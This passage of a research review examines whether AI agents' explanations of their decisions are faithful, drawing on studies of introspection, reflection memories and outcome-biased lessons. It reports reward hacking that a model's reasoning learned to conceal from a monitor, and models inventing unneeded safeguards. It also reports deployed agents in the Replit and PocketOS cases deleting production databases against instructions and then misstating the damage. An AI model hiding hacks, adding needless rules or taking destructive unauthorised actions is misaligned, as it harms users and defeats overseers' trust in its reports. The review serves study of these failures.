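Here x is the original activation, and α sets the strength of the push and whether it is towards "yes" or "no". The push often turned correct answers into wrong ones, more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did. The unrelated pushes also changed some answers, since a model that is too disrupted to reason and guesses between two answers will change about half of them.

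On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model normally stated a true premise and answered correctly. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and reached the wrong answer. In other altered cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. In a considerable number, it made both errors, especially after strong pushes. The invented premises are the most worrying for anyone who relies on explanations, because they make an answer the researchers imposed look like the result of a coherent argument.

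The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, it may have partly influenced the choice of the last word rather than an earlier commitment. They also tested one reasoning model and had some success predicting its answers early, but little success changing them. Current agents are more like that model than like the other five.

A model's stated reasons can still be true even if it clearly committed to a choice before writing them. The export agent's activations may favour tool A as soon as it has read the log, before it writes any of its trace. If the success rates produced that preference, "A has the better record" is the true reason, even though writing it down made no difference to the choice. What Cox and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning is therefore broader than post-hoc rationalization, which requires that the stated reasons did not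 produce the choice. They also describe a case where a model would do better to ignore its written reasoning, because it already knows the answer to an easy question and its scratchpad contains a mistake.

### Comparing an explanation with the trace

In another part of their study, Yang and colleagues compared a model's reasoning trace with the explanation it gave the user straight afterwards. This comparison is closer to the operator's question in the morning, because the explanation comes after the reasoning. They tested eight open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and looked for several faults. Sometimes the model gave the user a different answer from the one in its trace, which they call self-disagreement. Sometimes the answers matched, but the explanation described a different way of reaching them.

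Self-disagreement exceeded 30% in the two smallest models, counting only cases in which a cue or a change of setting had already altered the answer. The figure therefore doesn't show how often these models contradict themselves in ordinary use. The paper reports that all eight models gave explanations that misdescribed their reasoning. In one example, the model noted in its trace that its result was not among the options and attributed this to a typo or a miscalculation. In its explanation, it then told the user that, based on the information provided, the answer was A.

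The trace expressed doubt that the later explanation left out, even though the system had not learned the outcome in between. If the export agent sounds confident when explaining a successful run, the success may therefore not be the cause. A condition in which the agent explains its actions without learning the outcome would show whether it is.

When the researchers told Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to keep responses within each model's own average length, both models became less likely to mention the cues that had influenced them. The share of the response that consisted of reasoning also fell, from 78% to 33% for Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 37% for Qwen3-4B. An operator who limits reasoning to save money may therefore get a less complete trace.

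These comparisons treat the trace as the standard, so they can't detect an error that the trace and the explanation share. They also rely on GPT-4.1-mini to decide whether two texts describe the same reasoning. A summary that leaves out an abandoned idea might count as different reasoning, even if every reason in it is real.

### Poker players and their reasons

A game gives researchers facts to check an explanation against. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play Texas hold'em poker against one another and against simple rule-based players. Before each action, the model wrote down its decision and a short account of its reasons. The researchers compared the account and the action with facts such as the model's estimated chance of winning and the cost of staying in the hand. The model didn't yet know how its action would turn out, so hindsight about that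 action can't explain any faults in these accounts.

Language models acting as auditors classed 43% of 2,427 explanations as rationalized, while a fixed set of rules classed 21% that way. Both rates rose after players could see the shared cards:

| Stage of the hand | Explanations | Rationalized, according to language models | Rationalized, according to rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
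| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The auditors' rates also varied between the agents, from 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55% for GPT-4.1-mini.

These figures don't show how often the agents misreported their reasons. Wang and colleagues counted an explanation as rationalized if it contained contradictions, justified the action implausibly or left out beliefs relevant to the decision. But a weak player can act on a bad reason and report it truthfully. Under these rules, all 278 high-risk actions counted as rationalized, compared with 11% of the others, and Wang and colleagues write at one point that the rules apply only to the action taken. The rules may therefore detect doubtful play more than doubtful explanations. The auditors' judgments are also uncertain evidence, because they became less reliable after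 the shared cards appeared, which is when the auditors found the most faults.

If harder decisions fail more often and also lead to worse explanations, an operator comparing an agent's accounts of its failed and successful runs could mistake the effect of difficulty for hindsight contamination. This is another reason for an outcome-swap test to pair the same decision with both outcomes.

The poker study also gives some evidence that an agent's recorded beliefs can affect its actions. Each agent kept a numerical profile of its opponents, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. The researchers changed one score, kept everything else the same and reran the decision, with 50 runs for each model and direction of change. Changing the aggressiveness score changed the agents' actions in about 26% of cases, and 89% of the shifts went in the expected direction. An agent that says it folded because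 an opponent was aggressive may therefore be naming a real cause, although the experiment did not check whether agents cited the altered score.

### Words the model did not choose

Conversation alone can't show whether a model has any access to the causes of its behaviour, because models have learned from human writing how people describe their own thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead altered the activations of Claude models and checked whether the models' reports changed to match. Anthropic first released this work in 2025, and the most capable models tested were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

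Lindsey sets several conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence can't run through text the model has already written, so an agent that rereads its transcript and infers what it was thinking doesn't qualify, even if it is right. The model must also register its own state before putting it into words, which the experiments don't directly demonstrate.

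One of the experiments is about intention. The researcher writes the beginning of the model's response, including a word that doesn't fit the conversation, such as "bread". In the next turn, the model describes the word as an accident. The researcher then repeats the conversation with the same text, but adds activations representing "bread" at a point before the word appears. This time, the model accepts the word as intentional.

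The two conversations contain the same words, so rereading the transcript can't explain the difference. A model processes text in order, so the activations it computes before a word don't depend on that word, but they can carry information about what the model was going to write. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the model refers back to these activations to judge whether it was responsible for its earlier response. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly, and some other models showed it to a lesser degree.

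This experiment is some of the best evidence that a model's account of its past behaviour can draw on more than the visible text. At least some models can also use the internal states they recompute or reload over an unchanged transcript. But the experiment also shows that the resulting account can be wrong. The model had not chosen "bread" in either conversation, and altering a few internal states was enough to make it say that it had.

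An agent may also be able to identify the action it intended without being able to identify why it intended it. The export agent might detect that it was about to call tool A, but not whether the success rates or the order of the list led it to choose A. The experiment tested only whether the intention could be identified. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning may weaken even that ability, because the agent would then recompute the activations before the call from the log alone, without its notes comparing the tools, and those activations might indicate A less clearly.

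### Choice blindness in models

The "bread" experiment resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended choosing a photograph they had rejected. In both, the researcher replaces the subject's choice and then asks about it. People missed most of the swaps, whereas Claude disowned the inserted word. But Claude had the easier task, because "bread" was out of place in the conversation, while the second photograph was a plausible choice.

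A closer equivalent would replace an agent's choice with a reasonable alternative. A tester could edit the export agent's transcript so that it shows a call to tool B instead of tool A, and ask, "Why did you choose B?" The agent might notice the swap and say the call doesn't match its assessment of the tools, or it might explain a choice it never made by saying it preferred B for its reliability. The tester should try this with and without the reasoning trace, since an agent that can read "A has the better record" could spot the swap without any introspection.

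Adding an outcome to this test would connect it to hindsight. If agents disown the call to B more often after a timeout than after a success, the outcome affects even whether they recognise an action as their own. Cox and colleagues' experiment shows that models can produce reasons for an answer that someone else has imposed, but the model wrote those reasons before giving the answer, whereas an operator asks for them afterwards.

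### What models can report about their internal states

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that someone might insert a "thought" into its processing and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey created one such thought by recording the model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. With this pattern added, Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought connected with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the thought.

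Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified inserted patterns about 20% of the time, and only when the researcher used the best layer of the network and the right strength. The production models never reported a pattern in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. A positive report was therefore evidence of a pattern, but the models did not report most of the inserted patterns. Lindsey also warns that models may invent the other details in their answers. For instance, the wording of the question may have led Opus 4.1 to describe the pattern as standing out unnaturally.

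Later experiments support the basic finding and narrow what it means. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection experiment in large open-source models. Those models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they then tended to name common, concrete things unrelated to the inserted thought.

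An agent might correctly report that something was odd about its choice of tool and then invent a cause that sounds likely, such as "I was careless" after a failure. An operator would find it hard to judge an explanation that mixes real detection with invention. This is a hypothesis about agents, because the experiments inserted artificial patterns and did not ask the models to explain decisions.

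Training after the initial learning from text also affects these abilities. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models answered in the assistant persona they acquire in this training. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to refuse to take part, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. An operator therefore can't assume a new version of a model will report on itself as accurately as the last. Success in one kind of introspection also doesn't guarantee success in another. In Opus 4 and 4.1, two of the abilities were most sensitive to changes about two thirds of the way through the network, while recognising an inserted word depended most on an earlier layer.

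### When training penalises written reasoning

Developers can accidentally make reasoning traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same training run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's main figures.

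The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such terms would have shown a large improvement as the behaviour got worse.

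If those features rose in line with the hacking, the number of silent hacks grew by a larger factor than their share of all hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned in the reasoning. By the end there would have been 126 hacks, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned, so the number of silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

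In a comparable run, the training process could no longer see the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause. The evidence is from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The mechanism is still simple enough to be a concern, because a penalty on visible reasoning rewards a model as much for not mentioning the shortcut as for not taking it.

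Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned almost 89% of its hacks, far more than the share of hints that Chen and colleagues' models often acknowledged. The two rates come from different models and different ways of counting, but the tasks may also explain part of the gap. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but it may have to plan a programming shortcut in words. This would fit Cox and colleagues' finding that answers are harder to predict in advance on tasks where reasoning helps more.

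Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, according to a benchmark that did not exist when Google released the model. A model with this control could leave a relevant factor out of its reasoning, but the benchmark score doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro does so without being told to.

### What the timing of a trace guarantees

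The export agent wrote its trace before the timeout, so the timeout can't have influenced it, provided the log holds the original text and not a rationale that software generated later. The timeout could have influenced an explanation written the next morning, even if that explanation is accurate. The trace is therefore better evidence of what the agent was considering when it chose. It may still be wrong, since models also leave out cues and invent premises in traces written before the outcome.

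An agent that takes the first tool in the list may still cite A's better record, both in its trace and the next morning, so agreement between the two accounts doesn't show that either is true. To find out what drove the choice, the operator can rerun it from the stored inputs instead of asking the agent to explain it. One set of reruns should reverse the order of the tools, and another should keep the order and swap their success rates. An agent that follows the success rates will choose A in the first set and B in the second, while one that follows the list order will choose B in the first and A in the second. Each set needs several runs, and the agent must write its reasoning afresh each time, because it may follow the old trace's conclusion if that trace stays in the context.

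## How agents explain their own successes and failures

The export agent explains itself only when the operator asks. Many other agents write an account after every run because the software around them requests one and stores it. The agent reads the account before its next attempt and may act on it. If the result of a run distorts the account, the distortion can affect decisions long after the conversation has ended.

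### How agents write lessons from finished runs

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this method. One model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A second model reads the attempt and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The software adds this reflection to the context for the next attempt, without changing the models. It usually keeps only the last one to three reflections.

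The score was often just "success" or "failure", so the reflecting model had to work out which of many actions had caused the failure. The method still helped. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over showing the agent its last attempt alone. These results show that reflections can be useful, but not that they are true. Advice to search the kitchen more systematically might help even if the last attempt failed for another reason.

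*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to successful runs. After each run, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The software then prompts for strategies that worked if the verdict is success, or for ways to prevent the problem if the verdict is failure. Each resulting lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

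On a benchmark of web tasks, this memory raised success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. For shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. But the judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping runs, so the software would have asked for the wrong kind of lesson in the rest. Simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates, which suggests that the memory still works when some runs are mislabelled. However, average success rates can't show whether each lesson gave the right reasons.

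*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes accounts of its finished attempts, with any available feedback in view, and is then trained on them. If the feedback distorted those accounts, an operator couldn't fix the trained model by editing or deleting a file, as they could if the accounts were only stored in a memory file.

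### A lesson written after bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki tested whether a chance outcome can mislead an agent through the lesson the agent writes from it. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two tools of known reliability. In scripted runs, an agent made a good decision by calling the tool with the better record, or a bad one by calling the other. Each decision appeared once with a success and once with a temporary error, so the outcome gave no information about whether the decision was good.

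A model read the scripted run and wrote a lesson from it, following ReasoningBank's instructions with minor changes. A fresh session of the same model then chose which tool to call first in the next run. This reader saw the reliability log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. The item could be:

- the lesson from that run
- the lesson from the same decision with the opposite outcome
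- an irrelevant fact about the task
- an order to use the worse tool, with no reason given

Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance and collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 models on October 9, 2026. The readers had enough evidence to reject a bad lesson, because the log covered at least 180 past runs of each tool.

After a good decision, readers chose the worse tool for the next run at these rates:

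| Memory item | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from that run | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A reported failure might drive readers away from the better tool even without a lesson. To separate the two influences, Nakayashiki used a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the effect of the outcome on readers with an irrelevant fact from its effect on readers with a lesson:

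(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The failure alone moved readers by 0.3 points, so nearly all of the change depended on the lesson.

The lesson's effect also depended on the failure. When readers saw the failure lesson but learned that the previous run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. When they saw the success lesson after a failure, the rate was 0.4%. The failure lesson may have given readers advice on how to respond to a failure, or made the failure more prominent by repeating it. Nakayashiki can't distinguish between these explanations, because no reader received a note that repeated the failure without giving advice.

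Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After a bad decision, the same calculation, with success now as the misleading outcome, gives

(0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points

with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. An agent that got lucky with the worse tool did not go on to prefer it. This doesn't show that agents never take undeserved credit. The experiment measured the next choice of tool, and a lesson could praise a careless decision without outweighing a log that clearly favours the other tool. The two scripted decisions also differed in another way, since the agent gave a reason for the good one and none for the bad one.

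### What the lessons advised

Nakayashiki prints three lessons that misled their readers, chosen by rules set before the search. In one, Grok 4.7 wrote, "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone", and called the historical success rate a weak tie-break. The scripted agent had chosen its tool for that reason, and the log for this task included a statement that failures were independent. The lesson comes close to hindsight contamination because Grok 4.7 treated a sound reason as a mistake after an accidental failure.

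A lesson by Qwen 3.8 Max is harder to fault. It advises switching to the other tool within the same run if the first one fails. The reader applied this advice to the first call of the next run, where it made no sense. Some of the 11.2 points may therefore come from readers misapplying reasonable advice rather than from distorted accounts of the failure. Nakayashiki did not measure how often each happened.

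Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a lesson similar to the sound reply to the operator. It described the failure as "expected variance", estimated the odds at roughly 1 in 8 and recommended keeping the more reliable tool.

The average of 11.6% hides large differences between models. This table gives the rate at which readers chose the worse tool after a failure of the better one, first with ReasoningBank's instructions and then with two alternatives:

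| Model | Original instructions | Added note on decision quality | One instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
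| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so a model's low rate could mean that it wrote better lessons or was better at ignoring bad ones. Searching the lessons for the name of the worse tool would not have revealed the problem. Two thirds of Opus 5.5's failure lessons named that tool but never led a reader to choose it, while none of Grok 4.7's named it.

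A model's resistance to direct orders didn't predict its resistance to misleading lessons either. Kimi K3 never obeyed the unexplained order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it 4 times in 1,024, yet both followed misleading lessons in more than a tenth of cases. A lesson that gives reasons may be harder to dismiss than an unexplained order, though the experiment didn't test this.

Half of the logs included a note that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 in the rest. Without the note, a reader might reasonably suspect that the better tool had just broken, so not every switch was a clear error. The lesson still gave readers no new evidence. Nakayashiki treats the comparison as descriptive because the two halves used different tasks.

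### Instructions that presuppose a fault

ReasoningBank's failure instruction requires the model to "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then write lessons or strategies to prevent the failure. It doesn't mention that the agent may have chosen well and been unlucky. A model that follows this instruction after the export agent's timeout has to find something to change, and the choice of tool is the obvious candidate.

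Nakayashiki tried two remedies. One was a note asking the model to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the average rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other gave the model the same instruction after successes as after failures, and told it that it could say nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%, but it made two changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Neither remedy worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4's rate barely changed with either.

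The single instruction also allows a cleaner comparison, because only the outcome of the run differs. With the original instructions, a failure also changes the questions the model has to answer about the run. Readers who knew that the last run had failed still chose the worse tool in 3.1% of cases with a lesson written from the failure, against 0.4% with one written from a success. This suggests that the outcome can change the advice even without a leading instruction. The evidence is weaker, however, because Mistral Large 4 produced 39 of the 86 worse choices behind the 3.1%, and the stricter of Nakayashiki's two statistical tests did not confirm the difference-in-differences for this instruction.

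Every failure in the experiment was an accident, and Nakayashiki warns that the remedies might also stop agents from learning when a failure means a tool really has broken. The experiment covered only one lesson, read once, in invented tasks. The readers named a tool but didn't run it. In practice, lessons accumulate and agents may lack the log, so the effect could be larger or smaller. The study doesn't estimate how often working agents face this kind of choice.

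Other lesson-writing systems make similar assumptions. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) prompts a model to identify the decisions that caused a failure, and defines a failure cause as a decision that the agent "made, or did not make". For each decision, the model must cite what happened next as evidence. This ties the lesson to the record, but a model could still blame the choice of tool A and cite the timeout itself as evidence.

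*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when told about failures that never happened. The models read records of a simple board game in which every move was labelled legal. They could then add safeguards to the software around the player, including one that blocked a "special-rule violation". No such violation occurred in the records, so the right response was to add no safeguards.

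In 15 of 60 runs, the models added this safeguard anyway and cited a violation. They usually objected to repeated moves to the same square, which the game allowed. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never made the error. It occurred only when three conditions coincided:

- **A familiar pattern.** The records contained a repeated square, which resembles something that real board games restrict. Other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, produced no invented violations in 180 runs.
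- **Possible unstated rules.** One sentence saying that the rules were complete and the labels authoritative reduced the count from 15 to 0.
- **A presupposed failure.** The instruction said that the models would see "failing games". A neutral instruction also reduced the count to 0.

A count of 0 in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. The problem also returned when models could add safeguards over four rounds but never remove them. The unnecessary safeguard then appeared in 11 of 60 sequences, even with a neutral instruction. The role of adding safeguards seems to have itself pushed the models to find a fault.

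Wang and colleagues prevented this by accepting a safeguard only if the model cited a game and a program could confirm that the safeguard fixed a real failure in it. This check always accepted the useful safeguards and never the unnecessary one. The export agent's software could apply a similar check to the lesson that the agent never compared the tools, and should reject it if the reasoning trace contains the comparison.

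### When stored explanations are wrong

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined existing logs of a Reflexion agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. In 16 of the 50 household tasks that had needed any reflection, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave.

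These notes were wrong about the task itself, which the agent could read again at the start of every attempt. But the study can't show that failure caused the error, because the agent wrote reflections only after failures. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, so this mistake may be rare in current models. A reflection that names the right object can still be wrong about other things.

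The evidence that the notes did harm is weaker. Without any memory, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It failed the other 14 within its limit of ten attempts. The paper says the original agent solved none of the 16 within that limit, but its table lists most of them as solved. It would also be odd for an agent to finish so many tasks while its notes consistently named the wrong object. A mismatch between the logs and the task names could produce the same count of zero, so the result needs checking.

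Dixit and colleagues also tested a remedy that left the model less to guess. A program picked out the actions that had no effect or that the agent had repeated, and the model had to explain those steps. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The equivalent for the export agent would be to supply the exact error message instead of the word "failed". This would help the agent describe what happened, but it could still attribute the failure to the wrong decision.

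### Past cases with a recorded verdict

Some systems store past cases with their results and leave the model to draw its own conclusions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using refund, warranty and claim requests. They chose 65 close calls under the policies of nine companies and agencies and showed each with three near-identical past cases. In this study, a "recorded outcome" is the decision to approve or deny a past request, not whether that decision later turned out well.

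Changing the labels on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 points, even though the facts of the cases stayed the same. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The model approved the request in none of six trials when the past cases were labeled "deny" and in all six when they were labeled "approve". One of its reasons for approving was that an advertised amenity did not work, which sounds like an application of the policy even though the labels had changed the verdict.

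Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the labels. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and Sol moved away from the labels in one set of cases. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, and telling it not to rely on those decisions reduced the effect to 29.1. An instruction to disregard the outcome of a run might also work only partly.

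The past cases still affected decisions after their labels were removed. All six Claude and GPT models were less likely to approve the new request after seeing unlabelled cases with strong grounds for approval than after seeing cases with weak grounds, possibly because the new request looked weak by comparison. An agent's stored runs could therefore still influence its decisions after their outcomes are deleted.

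Past decisions can legitimately guide how an agent applies a vague policy, but an accidental timeout doesn't show whether the agent chose well. The strength of the other evidence probably matters too. Yao and colleagues selected requests that could go either way, while Nakayashiki's readers had a log that clearly favoured one tool, and a reported failure without a lesson hardly changed their judgments. The similarity of the cases also matters. When DeepSeek saw past cases resembling a different request, the effect of the labels fell to 6.3 points, which could have been chance. An agent that runs the same export every night may therefore be especially susceptible, because its memory is full of nearly identical cases.

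### Blaming oneself or the circumstances

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in language models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures that could be the fault of either the agent or something outside it. Half involved a user and an agent, and half involved one agent planning and another carrying out the plan. Each model tested judged every record twice, once as the agent that had acted and once as an outside reviewer.

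In the cases with two agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict with its role in 39 of 100 records. In 31 of these, it blamed outside causes when it was the actor and blamed the agent when it was the reviewer. In the other 8, it did the reverse. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 26 records, 23 in the first direction and 3 in the reverse. Random variation alone should have produced about as many changes in each direction, so the role itself appears to affect the verdict.

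In the cases with a user, by contrast, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of 100 records and changed its verdict in the other 6. The operator's question to the export agent is this kind of case, so the agent may be more likely to blame itself than to make excuses. The records were designed to have no correct answer, so the 94% isn't an error rate, but a model that almost always blames the agent probably isn't weighing the details of each case.

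To test whether models assign blame correctly, Li and colleagues used a system that retrieves evidence and then has a model answer a question from it. They counted a failure as external if the retrieved evidence was insufficient, and otherwise as the model's own. They trained a small model to write down the reaction its role as actor or reviewer suggested, challenge that reaction with the evidence, and then reach a conclusion. On financial questions, the trained model assigned blame correctly in 71.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the original model prompted in both roles. The share of cases in which it made excuses as the actor but blamed the agent as the reviewer fell from 22.7% to 5.4%. Its verdict still changed with its role in 12.4% of cases.

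The models in the 200-record test had not taken the actions they were judging; a prompt told them which role to play. The test also covered only failures, so it can't show whether a model in the actor's role would take credit for a success.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents based on Llama 3.3 70B made decisions in pairs, then rated their share of the credit after a good result or the blame after a bad one. Human participants claimed more credit than blame, mainly because of the more cautious partner in each pair, who averaged 0.47 for credit and 0.30 for blame. The agents showed a smaller gap overall, but they chose the middle of the scale in 74% of trials, which may reflect a habit of giving neutral ratings more than a balanced view of their own part. The agents did not have to explain their choices.

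### The experiment that is still missing

Literature searches have found no experiment that takes a model's own decision, varies only the reported outcome, and scores the model's explanation against its earlier reasoning trace. Nakayashiki's experiment varies the outcome this way, but it uses scripted decisions and measures the model's next choice of tool. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) has 15 models make their own choices between two responses, then tells them that they preferred the one they rejected, while their original answer remains in the context. It misreports the model's choice but does not vary the reported outcome.

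Before running a new experiment, researchers could learn something from the full records that Nakayashiki has published. These include more than 11,000 lessons that models wrote under the single instruction, half after successes and half after failures. Researchers could remove any mention of the result from each lesson, then ask readers who don't know the outcomes to classify how it describes the original choice. If the failure lessons more often call the same choice careless, the outcome has changed the models' account of a decision as well as their advice. However, a scripted agent rather than the model made the decision.

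## Reports from deployed agents asked to explain damage

When a deployed agent destroys something, its user tends to ask why, and two users have published the answers they got. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live production database. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor did the same to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Each agent was explaining its own decision to the person it had harmed. These cases are closer to the export agent's situation than any of the experiments are, but nobody could rerun them with a different outcome.

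### The Replit agent that "panicked"

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app by telling Replit's agent what he wanted. He posted about it on X as he went. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on July 17, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day" and had covered up bugs with invented data. At about the same time, the agent wrote an apology email at his request. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

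On July 18 Lemkin found the database gone. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes, listed the instructions it had broken, and said the lost data covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When asked to score the damage, it answered 95 out of 100. Lemkin then asked why, and it said it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked instead of thinking". It also told him he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data.

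Other evidence bears on these statements very unevenly:

| What the agent said | What else is known |
|---|---|
| It deleted production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this on July 20 |
| It broke a freeze | Lemkin says so too, and Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes |
| A rollback was impossible | False, since Lemkin got the data back |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Doubtful, since Lemkin had been building the app for nine days |
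| Its queries had come back empty | The database's query log could settle this |
| It panicked | Nothing outside the agent's own text supports this |

In his first question, Lemkin already stated what had happened, how extensive the damage was and that the agent had done wrong, so the agent could do little but agree. By the time he asked why, the transcript also included his accusations and the agent's apology and full admission of guilt. The explanation that the agent panicked fits that conversation well, regardless of why it ran the command.

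The empty query results that the agent cited could have prompted its command only if they came back before it ran the command. If they came back afterwards, the agent was citing a result of the deletion as its cause, which would be a clear case of hindsight contamination. Timestamps would settle the order, but The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post the whole sequence of events or his exact prompts. In a statement reproduced by NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so he evidently did not think the agent's account had settled it.

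No log of queries could confirm that the agent panicked. The agent also seems to have given a second reason. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reports that the agent said it had assumed the change would be safe. Panicking is rather different from thinking a step is harmless. Both can't easily be the main reason for the same command, though an agent could have moved from one to the other within a few steps.

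The agent may have made the false statement about the rollback out of ignorance, rather than hindsight or deceit. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", so it may not have known what Replit's software could restore. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for its further claim, which SaaStr quotes, to have "destroyed all database versions", because that was a false statement about its own actions. A claim about whether data can be recovered isn't a reason for a past action, so it falls outside the definition of hindsight contamination. But the agent's known and probable errors, about the rollback, the versions and the months of work, all made the damage sound worse than it was.

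### The PocketOS agent and its broken rules

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an incident at his company on April 24, 2026. Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for an access token for Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could do anything else.

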